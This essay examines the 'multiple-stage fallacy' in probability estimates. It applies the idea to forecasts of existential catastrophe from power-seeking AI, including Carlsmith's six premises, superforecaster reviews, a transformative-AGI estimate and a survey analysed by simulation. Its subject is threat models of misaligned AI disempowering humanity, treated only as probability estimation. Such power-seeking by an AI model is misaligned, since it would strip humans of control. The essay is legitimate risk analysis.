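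AronT also found that Carlsmith's reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too. For example, reviewers who expected alignment to be difficult were also more likely to expect disempowerment. AronT warns against trusting so few answers very much. Differences between reviewers also don't show that any of them failed to update, since one may believe in the hidden appeal and another may not, and both may have conditioned correctly. AronT is about 75% confident in the overall case but hasn't seen good evidence that multiplying stages gives low answers in practice.

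Ignoring dependence between stages can also make the final estimate too high. For example, a serious accident could make governments more careful, which would make a later catastrophe less likely. A critic who says the stages are correlated therefore needs to explain what connects them and whether that connection makes the later stages more or less likely.

### Routes around a stage

Silver's list contained a stage that Trump could skip. According to Arbital, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that made up the sixth. Without the sixth stage, Silver's estimate would have been 3.1% instead of 1.6%. This was an error, but a smaller one than the others, and Yudkowsky didn't think omitted routes played a critical role in the forecast.

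Omitted routes matter more when the product is small. Suppose the probabilities of ten conditions multiply to 0.4%, but the outcome still has a 1% chance if one or more of the conditions fail. The true probability is then about 1.4%, and most of it comes from routes the analyst omitted. If the product were 40%, the same 1% chance would raise the total only to 40.6%. Someone who reports a very small product therefore needs to be very sure that every condition is necessary.

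The opposite mistake is to leave out a necessary condition, which makes the product too high. Someone listing conditions won't necessarily forget more routes to the outcome than obstacles, although a sceptic trying to explain why something won't happen probably will.

### Reluctance to say 95%

In March 2016 the market's combined 75% for the last two stages implied something like an 80% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then win at the convention. A forecaster who gave these numbers without a market to cite might have sounded overconfident. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are particularly likely to choose safer-sounding probabilities instead.

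This error grows with the number of conditions. If ten conditions each have a true probability of 99%, the probability that all ten hold is about 90%. An analyst who never goes above 90% for any condition can't give all ten together more than 35%, and one who never goes above 80% can't give them more than 11%. Each estimate looks cautious, but their product is far too low. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether this counted as overconfidence or underconfidence. Both descriptions are accurate, because being underconfident about each condition makes the analyst overconfident that the outcome won't happen.

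Avoiding extreme probabilities makes the total too low only when the stages are likely. Someone with this habit will also say 10% when the right answer is 2%, which makes the total five times too high. Not everyone avoids extremes, either. Kokotajlo gave Carlsmith's last premise 98%, and Thorstad gave the premise about alignment difficulty 0.1%.

An analyst can check for this bias by splitting a stage in two and estimating the probability of each half. If the product of the halves is much lower than the original estimate, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The check also works on lists of possible failures. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) admits that an early version of his estimate for cryonics had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He reduced them in a later version after other people pointed this out.

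### Kaufman's defence and the record of the method

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that might go wrong, put a probability on each, and concluded that revival was unlikely. Yudkowsky called this "an absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy and said Kaufman had made the first two errors and invited the third.

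Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. As he had explained in a footnote, each was the chance of a failure given that none of the failures listed above it had occurred. For instance, he counted the bankruptcy of the cryonics organization only in cases where society hadn't collapsed. He saw one main path to revival, scanning the brain and running it as a simulation, and gave physical revival less than 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work, had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up, and would have signed up if the total had been high enough.

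This answers the accusation that Kaufman multiplied the wrong kind of probability, but it doesn't settle whether he updated enough, which he concedes is difficult to do. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave a reason to doubt that he did. On Kaufman's numbers, it would be very surprising if everything went well up to and including long-term storage. One explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. This is a plausible common cause, which Yudkowsky's post did not identify, but nobody in the discussion worked out how much it would change the total.

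Kaufman defends the method in general by pointing to conversion funnels. To predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, a business estimates what share will click, what share of those will put something in the basket, and what share of those will pay. He says such estimates are much better than a guess at the overall rate. But businesses can often measure each share among people who completed the previous step, so the figures are already conditional on that step. Someone estimating the chance of a first AI catastrophe has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and then judge how likely the next one is, and Yudkowsky expects people to make the mistake there.

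One commenter on Kaufman's post had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments. The commenter remembered that the top forecasters used the method "all the time" and that nobody considered it inaccurate. This is one person's recollection, and tournament questions usually resolve within a year or so. Another forecaster, commenting on Carlsmith's report, remembered using at most about four steps. Still, the first commenter's recollection counts against Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method completely, because the top forecasters' accuracy had been measured.

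Others have jokingly replied to the charge by naming a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The chain rule is a theorem and holds for any number of stages. The joke is aimed at people who call a long product fallacious without looking for a mistaken number in it. Yudkowsky's explanation of the fallacy avoids this mistake because it concerns the numbers people put in, but his advice never to multiply stages comes close to making it.

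### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

A much more detailed estimate appeared in 2023, and its authors had read about Silver. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, were entering a contest that Open Philanthropy ran. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI", set the limit at $25 an hour, and took the question to be whether such systems would be in use on a large scale by 2043. These are their probabilities, each conditional on the ones above, with a second set for 2100:

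| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
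| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether their framework is "a trick" and answer that it isn't. They say they set the probability for chip production well above what they would expect in a world without AGI, and also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, because rivals and governments would react to AGI. They include the column for 2100 to show that the method can give a high answer. It does show that they were willing to write 98% or 99% when they believed it, so a general fear of extreme numbers can't explain the 0.4%.

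The length of the list is not the main reason for the low total either. A conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part, so the 16% for cost alone rules out most of the 10% to 45% range that the contest's judges had given. If a critic accepts only the estimates for the first three conditions and gives all the others 100%, the total is still 3.8%.

The 16% depends heavily on how much computation a human brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. An AGI that needed that much would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023. Their estimate is at the top of the range in an earlier report by Carlsmith. At the bottom of that range, about 10¹⁵, a single leading chip of 2023 would have been enough, at about $2.50 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend the high figure by arguing that real neurons are far more complicated than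 artificial ones, but they allow that an AGI might need much less computation than a brain. For anyone who finds 0.4% absurd, this estimate is probably the first thing to question, and it has little to do with multiplying stages.

### Which of the ten are necessary

Low cost is necessary because the definition requires it. The definition also requires robots if "nearly all" valuable tasks include physical ones, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who disagree to set the probability for robots to 100%. Enough chips and power for a large workforce are necessary only on their reading that the systems must be in wide use by 2043, whereas the contest was about AI that people *can* train to do the work. Setting the probabilities for robots and for chip and power production to 100% raises the total from 0.4% to about 1.4%.

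The condition about learning is less clear. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that people need 20 to 30 years of experience to learn complex jobs, so AGIs that learned in the same way would arrive too late. They list simulations, large collections of recorded human work, and many agents that share what they learn as faster alternatives. Any one of these would be enough, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still give the condition only a 40% probability. The condition also overlaps somewhat with the one about algorithms, since an algorithm that meets the contest's definition must already make quick training possible.

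The bigger concern for a threat model is that none of this is necessary for a catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a system that only has to design one devastating weapon needn't be cheap, versatile or available in large numbers. Their 0.4% is for AI that transforms the economy, so it would be a mistake to use it as the first factor in an estimate of existential risk. Carlsmith's timelines premise requires much less, and he gave it 65% by 2070.

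### Which of them share a cause

Cost and chip production both depend on how much computation an AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know this, but they don't seem to have applied it fully. For the production condition, they consider seven equally likely cases, from under 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to over a billion. They assume 50 chips per wafer, and chips 100 times as powerful as those of 2023 for the same price, about $2.50 an hour. At that price, running the chips from 100 million wafers would cost $110 trillion a year. They have in mind a trillion hours of work a year, so each hour would cost $110, more than four times their cost limit.

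The three largest cases should therefore have failed the cost condition already. This holds even if those cases are about training the systems rather than running them, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include the cost of training in their $25. Removing the three cases raises the probability for production from 46% to 79%, and the total from 0.4% to 0.7%. The correction is small, but it shows that forecasters can count the same obstacle twice even when they state their probabilities as conditional.

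A more important common cause is AI that speeds up research. If early systems were good at research, they might improve algorithms, training, chips and robots together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this is unlikely to help much by 2043. They point out that steam engines, electricity and computers all helped produce more of themselves without a sudden takeoff, and that chip factories take years to build. But suppose someone gives a 10% probability to a world in which AI research makes each of the five technical conditions 90% likely. That world alone contributes 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 5.9 percentage points, to the probability that all five hold. The corresponding figure from the table is 1.1%, so a reader who takes that possibility seriously can't use the table's numbers as they stand.

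The last five conditions have a different problem. If the five technical conditions have all come true by 2043, transformative AGI exists and nothing has derailed it, so the last five should have a probability of nearly 100%, but in the table they multiply to 38%. The numbers make sense only if the technical conditions mean "this would happen by 2043 if nothing interfered". It is then legitimate to add the risk of a war or a pandemic, but the size of that risk depends on when AGI would arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume it would arrive in the last few years before 2043, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline, and they advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to lower these risk estimates substantially. Fast progress would therefore raise the probabilities of both the technical conditions and the last five.

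### The conditions in late 2026

Some of the evidence behind the table is now out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their 60% estimate for algorithms by noting that the self-driving company Waymo had worked for 14 years without reaching human-level performance. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, and its own analyses show far fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

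Chip production is also growing quickly. In the table, the case that needs a billion wafers has only a 5% chance of success. Production would have to grow by 85% a year for 15 years while chips became 100 times as powerful, so total computing power would grow 2.5-fold every year. AI computing power has grown very fast since 2023, but it would have to keep growing at this rate until the late 2030s to meet that case. The easier cases need much less growth.

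AI already does some skilled work, such as writing routine software, for much less than $25 an hour. The condition remains unmet because it requires a similar price for nearly all valuable work, much of which is neither well defined nor done at a desk. Still, the low price of AI's work on routine software makes it harder to believe that human-level work generally needs as much computation as the high estimate for the brain.

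### When the charge is fair

Yudkowsky's three premises describe only two ways for a product of probabilities to be too low. The factors can be too small, because people are reluctant to use extreme probabilities or fail to update on the earlier conditions being met. The estimate can also leave out a route to the outcome.

The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy is therefore fair when one or both of two errors make the product lower than the evidence supports. The analyst may have set at least one factor too low, given that all the earlier stages have happened, or left out a way for the outcome to occur without one of the stages. These errors must also outweigh any factors that are too high and any necessary conditions that are missing. A critic who makes the charge should be able to name the factor or the route, and say roughly how much it changes the total.

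## What the final number depends on

People who suspect a multiple-stage fallacy often point out that someone's estimates for the stages multiply to a lower number than the same person gives when judging the whole outcome at once. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave both kinds of estimate when they reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2022 and 2023. Their answers put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%, depending on which ones are used.

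### One group, three totals

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters answer the questions in Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, including ten labeled AI experts in the published results, first worked alone. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and change their answers, and other superforecasters added forecasts. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

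| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters alone (September 2022) | Superforecasters after discussion (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
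| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The first four premises together describe a world where misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The probability of this is 14% using Carlsmith's numbers and 10% using the final superforecaster medians, so they hardly disagree up to this point. But Carlsmith thinks such damage is eight times as likely to lead to the disempowerment of humanity as the superforecasters do, and he is much surer that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Their final probabilities differ by a factor of about 25 if one multiplies the premises together, but only by a factor of 5 if one uses the totals they stated.

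Carlsmith did not change his mind much. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on questions about 2070, since their track record covers much shorter periods. He did accept that he should lower his estimate a little, reasoning that the superforecasters' lower numbers should make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more confident.

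The 2.4% is the product of the superforecasters' answers to two separate questions. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it exists by then, a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity will have lost control of it and either gone extinct or had its potential drastically curtailed. This event is broader than Carlsmith's because it doesn't have to satisfy his premises about incentives or alignment difficulty and it allows 130 more years, so its higher probability is unsurprising. As an estimate of all the risk up to 2200, 2.4% would be too low, because it leaves out any AGI that arrives after 2070.

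The 0.2% and the 1% are harder to reconcile. Both are supposed to be the probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true.

### Medians do not multiply

One possible explanation involves no mistake by any of the forecasters. Here are three imaginary forecasters who have estimated two premises and multiplied correctly:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Product |
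|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Eli | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Fay | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 4%, but the median of the three products is 16%. No one's own estimates multiply to 4%. That figure combines Dara's low probability for the first premise with Eli's low probability for the second, and neither of them doubts both premises.

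The gap can also go the other way, as in the first round of the superforecaster study. In September 2022 the medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.9%, three times the median stated total. Eighteen of the forecasters gave numbers for every premise and for the total. The median of their individual products was about 0.2%, and the median of their stated totals was about 0.25%, which the table above rounds up. So as a group they were nearly consistent, and the 0.9% resulted from multiplying the group's medians instead of each forecaster's own numbers.

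Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median stated total rose from 0.3% to 1%. The product of the medians suggests that discussion made the superforecasters less worried, but their stated totals suggest the opposite. The public spreadsheet has individual answers only for the first round, so outsiders can't calculate the median of the individual products for May 2023. Without it, the difference between 0.2% and 1% is poor evidence that the superforecasters committed the multiple-stage fallacy.

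The individual answers are better evidence.

### Totals that do not match

The superforecasters got a question that earlier reviewers did not. It described the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

Of the eighteen forecasters with complete numbers in the first round, twelve stated a total that matches their product almost exactly. Most of them probably just multiplied. If so, their totals can't reveal what they would have said if nobody had shown them the premises. These are the other six:

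| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Expert #4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI Expert #9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI Expert #10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert #1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert #6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert #9 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Five of the six totals are higher than the products, as the critics of multiplication would expect. But Expert #10's gap may not be real, because this forecaster answered each question twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the two answers before publishing them. Multiplying the six averages doesn't generally give the average of the two products.

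Expert #9 gave the premises 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10%. The probability that all six hold can't exceed the lowest of these, so the expert's stated total of 15% can't be an answer to the same question. Perhaps the expert was estimating the risk of any catastrophe from AI, including ones that don't fit the premises. Or the last answers may have been overall probabilities rather than conditional ones, in which case multiplying them counted the same doubts several times.

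Expert #4 looks like a clearer case of this. The last three answers were 7%, 5% and 6%, and the stated total was 5%. As conditional probabilities, they would mean that AI very rarely does serious damage, the damage very rarely leads to disempowerment, and disempowerment is very rarely a catastrophe. They make more sense as overall probabilities, although a catastrophe through disempowerment still shouldn't be more likely than disempowerment. Expert #4 declined to make the written review public, so readers have only the numbers.

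Two of the forecasters without a single clear total seem to have had similar trouble. Non-expert #10 gave the total as "20% or around 0%". The 20% matches this forecaster's answer to the last premise, so it may be the chance of a catastrophe if everything else has already happened. The six answers multiply to 0.0002%, which is consistent with "around 0%". Non-expert #8 entered 0.01% for several questions. Carlsmith thought the text of the review supported other answers, including "less than .5%", and replaced the numbers in the spreadsheet.

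In these cases the product is probably too low, perhaps because some forecasters didn't suppose that the earlier premises were true when they answered the later questions. That is a simpler mistake than the insufficient updating that worried Yudkowsky. A form that showed the running product after each answer would probably have caught it, since few people who believe in a 5% risk would leave a result of 0.007% unchanged.

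Non-expert #6 is an exception. This forecaster gave 100% to both alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, and their answers multiplied to 16%, but their stated total was 12%. The outcome seemed less likely to this person when they considered it as a whole.

### Whether to trust the product or the direct estimate

There is experimental evidence that direct estimates, like products, can be wrong. Critics of decomposition assume that the error is in the product when someone's direct estimate is higher than their product.

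In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. She found that people's judgments of a compound event stay too close to the probability of its parts. People therefore overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one will. For example, seven independent events with a 90% chance each have only a 48% chance of all happening, but someone still thinking of the 90% would rather bet on all seven than on a coin toss.

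Knowing more about the separate events doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating their conjunction. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave some subjects more experience with the separate events. Those subjects' estimates then followed the true probabilities more closely, but they overestimated the conjunctions as much as before. A specialist who knows a lot about each of Carlsmith's six premises could still overestimate the probability that all of them are true.

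A direct estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe may be too high if the catastrophe needs many things to happen, or too low if any of several routes would be enough. The laboratory results come from problems where the experimenters knew the right probabilities, but nobody knows the right probability for alignment difficulty, and multiplying a bad guess by other probabilities doesn't correct it.

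Other experiments have compared the accuracy of the two approaches, mostly for quantities rather than probabilities. To estimate how many cups of coffee Londoners drink in a year, for instance, one can guess the total or multiply guesses for the population, the share who drink coffee, and the number of cups each drinker has in a year. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected the second method, decomposition, to help only when the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it. They reanalyzed two earlier studies and found that decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems of this kind, but not on six problems with more ordinary answers. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten more problems, and decomposition again helped when the values were extreme and uncertain.

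These results are mildly encouraging for Carlsmith's method, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain and may be very small. But decomposition has more error to correct when people guess numbers in the millions, since they can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A direct estimate of 10% can be too low by at most a factor of ten. The results also provide little evidence about whether people can suppose five unprecedented things and then judge how likely a sixth is.

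MacGregor also warns in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors in the parts. Suppose each of six estimates is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If three are too high and three too low, the errors cancel exactly. If all six are too low, the product is too low by a factor of more than 11. In the coffee example, there is no obvious reason why someone who underestimates the population should also underestimate the number of cups, but a person's general optimism or pessimism about AI can affect every answer.

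Forecasters can therefore find out what they believe by making both estimates and examining the mismatch. Expert #9's first four answers multiply to 27%. For a total of 15%, the last two would have to multiply to 55% instead of 1.5%, which means an existential catastrophe would have to be more likely than not once AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. If Expert #9 believes this, the answers for disempowerment and catastrophe need to be much higher. If not, the 15% needs to be lower, unless most of it comes from routes that Carlsmith's premises don't cover.

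### How 18.7% became 1.6%

Averaging across people or possible worlds can change the result even more than the form of the question does. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15% if somebody builds AGI, and said that a figure below 3% would greatly change its plans. In 2022 a health economist who posts as Froolow entered *'Dissolving' AI Risk* in a contest run by the fund and estimated the same risk at 1.6%.

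The inputs came from a survey of 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. The survey's questions resembled Carlsmith's but assumed AGI would exist and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Froolow also added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task, because the contest was only about AI that escapes human control. Multiplying the group's average estimates for the premises gives 18.7%.

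Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilizations when there seem to be so many places for them. For each premise separately, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, then it multiplies the answers together. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or more. Froolow concluded that people probably live in a low-risk world and that the AI risk community had been overestimating the danger.

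Low and high draws don't cancel out when multiplied. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a final draw of 100% doesn't bring the result back up. This explains why so many of the 5,000 results were small, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

If two premises each have a probability of 50%, the probabilities multiply to 25%. If each probability is instead uncertain, equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and the two are independent, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is then 9%, but the mean is still 25% because the one high product offsets the three low ones.

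This happens with any independent inputs. For two uncertain quantities X and Y,

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance measures how much X and Y tend to be high or low together. If they are independent, it is zero, so making them more uncertain without changing their means can't change the mean of their product. If they are positively correlated, more uncertainty raises that mean. In the example, if both premises are at 10% or both are at 90%, the mean product is 41%.

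The mean is also the relevant figure here. Suppose a fair coin flip determined whether people live in a world where the risk of catastrophe is 20% or one where it is 0.1%. Out of 2,000 worlds, 200 of the 1,000 with the higher risk end in catastrophe, as does one of the 1,000 with the lower risk. For someone who doesn't know how the coin landed, the chance of catastrophe is 201 in 2,000, or about 10%.

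Froolow's 1.6% is a different average, the geometric mean of odds. Calculating it means converting each of the n probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability. For the 20% world and the 0.1% world, this gives 1.6%. It would be a bad betting price, because anyone who offered those odds on a catastrophe would lose about six times as often as expected.

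The comparison with the Fermi paradox fails here because the mean number of alien civilizations doesn't show how likely it is that any exist. If a coin toss determines whether there are ten billion civilizations or none, the mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. In the AI case, each simulation produces a probability of catastrophe, so the arithmetic mean of those probabilities gives the overall probability.

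Under the essay, Froolow gave commenters enough figures to show where the reduction came from:

| How to combine the 42 people's answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each premise across people (geometric mean of odds), then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Shuffle answers between people, multiply, then take the ordinary mean | 9.6% |
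| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Shuffle answers between people, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Most of the fall comes from replacing the ordinary mean with the geometric mean of odds. This reduces the result from 9.6% to 1.6% with shuffled answers, and from 17.3% to 2.3% without shuffling. The 18.7% and 1.6% results use the same kind of average, but one applies it before multiplying and the other after.

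Shuffling has a smaller effect, but still cuts the ordinary mean nearly in half. One commenter imagined that one respondent, Aida, gives all six premises 10% and another, Bjorn, gives them all 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the mean of their totals is 47%. If their answers are shuffled, each premise has a mean of 54.5% and the mean product is only 2.6%. Shuffling mostly produces hybrids who agree with Aida about some premises and Bjorn about others, although no such person took part. If Aida and Bjorn disagree because of one underlying belief, such as how hard it is to control something smarter than we are, the hybrids don't represent a coherent view. Froolow called the method "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated, and estimated that correlation might be lowering the result by about half.

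The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine forecasts from several people. It has beaten the ordinary mean of probabilities in at least two large comparisons, and it treats a forecast of 99.99% as much more confident than one of 99%. These are reasons to apply it to each person's total, but they don't justify shuffling first. They also don't apply to a single person who is unsure which of several worlds is the real one.

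Froolow also asked the 42 respondents for the total directly. The average was 23.2%, close to the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the group's averages, and Froolow took this as a sign that people had answered consistently. (For the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.) This comparison has the same weakness as multiplying the superforecasters' medians, because it uses the product of the group's averages instead of each individual's product. According to Froolow's notes, the survey's averages are geometric means of odds, so 23.2% should be compared with the same kind of average of the individual products, which is 2.3%, ten times lower. A few tiny products can pull this kind of average down a long way, so the typical respondent was probably not inconsistent by a factor of ten, but the respondents were less consistent than Froolow's comparison suggested.

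The essay's advice to investigate whether our world is dangerous or safe does not depend on the 1.6%. Apart from the premise about deliberate misuse, the chance that a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity best separated dangerous worlds from safe ones in the simulations. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about that chance. Research that settled it would be valuable whether the average risk is 2% or 17%.

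### When the list itself is wrong

All of these figures take the premises as given. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered what to do about mistakes in the argument itself in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the risk that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated extremely low probabilities for this. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that the chance of a flaw in such a calculation could easily be greater than the probability it produced. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

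P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A calculation like Carlsmith's supplies only P(X|A). Take the product of the superforecasters' final medians, 0.2%, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong in some important way and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.2% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1 = 0.18% + 1% = 1.18%

The total is about 1.2%, six times the original product, and 85% of it comes from cases where the model is wrong. Even a large error in one of the six premises would affect the total less than these cases do. For example, doubling the superforecasters' answer for disempowerment would raise the total only from 1.18% to 1.36%.

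Different assumptions about the model give very different totals from the same 0.2%:

| Chance that the model is wrong | 1% risk if it is wrong | 10% risk if it is wrong | 30% risk if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21% | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 0.28% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 0.44% | 3.1% | 9.1% |

As with omitted routes, the correction matters most when the product is very small, and it can lower a large one. If the chance of error is 10% and the risk given an error is also 10%, Carlsmith's 5% becomes 5.5%, and a product of 40% becomes 37%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten conditions gave 0.4%, and their paper's title gives a figure of less than 1%. Someone who would otherwise have said 20% can accept that title only if the chance of an important mistake in the ten conditions is below about 3%.

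A model can be wrong even if its arithmetic is right. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb treated one form of lithium in its fuel as practically inert. The lithium added to the explosion, and the Castle Bravo test had about two and a half times the predicted yield. More careful estimates of the reactions they had included would not have helped. The corresponding mistake for AI would be to miss a route to catastrophe that avoids one of the six premises, or to use a premise whose terms don't fit the systems people end up building. People given an incomplete list of possible failures also tend not to notice how much is missing.

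This may partly explain why the superforecasters' median total in May 2023 was 1%. For example, a forecaster's answers might have multiplied to 0.2%. If that forecaster also saw a 10% chance that Carlsmith's model was wrong, and an 8% risk of catastrophe in that case, their total would be about 1%. Strictly, they should have left out the risk from the model being wrong, because the total was only for catastrophes in which all six premises are true. But they could easily have included it when filling in a column headed "existential catastrophe".

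The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), because the model can't supply it. The two 10% figures in the example are invented, and someone who uses them in every calculation will never find a risk of catastrophe below 1%, however implausible the scenario. Some fields have other evidence to draw on. Even if an astronomer has made a mistake in calculating that a particular asteroid will miss the Earth next year, the risk is still tiny, because nearly all asteroids miss. AI has no comparable record, so people estimate the probability directly, with whatever biases that brings. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his premises was a guess of this kind.

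Two people can therefore accept the same six probabilities and still disagree by a factor of five. One may think that things usually turn out fine when nobody has a good model of them, and put the risk in those cases at 0.5%, which gives a total of 0.23%. The other may think that building machines more capable than people goes badly unless somebody prevents it, and put the risk in those cases at 10%, which gives 1.2%. Examining the six premises more carefully won't settle this, because the two people disagree about what happens by default.

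## Whether catastrophe or survival needs many things to go right

Soares expects advanced AI to go badly by default. He thinks humanity survives only if several things go right, so in his view Carlsmith should have listed the conditions for survival rather than for catastrophe. He explains why this choice matters in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

### Which outcome gets the list

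People who want to look reasonably uncertain about a step tend to give it a probability near 50%. Soares points out that n steps at 50% multiply to 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the steps are about. Six steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith reached 5% with both six premises and three. That lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. Soares worries that the 5% mostly reflects the number of premises.

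Carlsmith's numbers fit this suspicion less well than they seem to. If the number of premises determined the answer, the short version's total should have been about eight times as high as the long one's. But the totals matched, because his probabilities averaged 61% in the long version and 36% in the short one (again geometric means). However, he had adjusted the two versions to agree, so the match doesn't rule out the suspicion.

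Soares also tested himself. His numbers for the three-premise version multiplied to 77%. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower total, filled them in quickly with 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and got 69%. Using more premises lowered his total by eight percentage points even though he was watching for this effect, and he considers both totals too low.

Carlsmith's appendix also has "positively framed" versions, whose premises are ways for things to go well. He included them because people often see scepticism as a virtue and so give low probabilities to whatever claims they are shown. Soares replies that this doesn't address his objection, because it only restates the 5% risk of catastrophe as a 95% chance of survival. Survival now needs only one of the premises to be true, so six premises at 50% give it a probability of 63 in 64.

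Soares wants a list of things that must *all* go right. Here is his example. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, it needs at least 20 years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that is competent about alignment. Someone trying to be suitably modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%:

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5%

That leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. They only illustrate how the same cautious habits can lead a person to estimate a small risk or a very large one, depending on whether they list the conditions needed for catastrophe or for survival.

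### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three things. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival is 30% when at least one of the three is missing, the overall probability of survival is 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%, about double the original figure.

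He thinks his own list does better in this respect, because nearly any story of an AI catastrophe includes a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power. He doubts that the exceptions, such as cases where alignment is easy and people fail at it anyway, make up half of the total risk. Even if they did, his 5% would only double.

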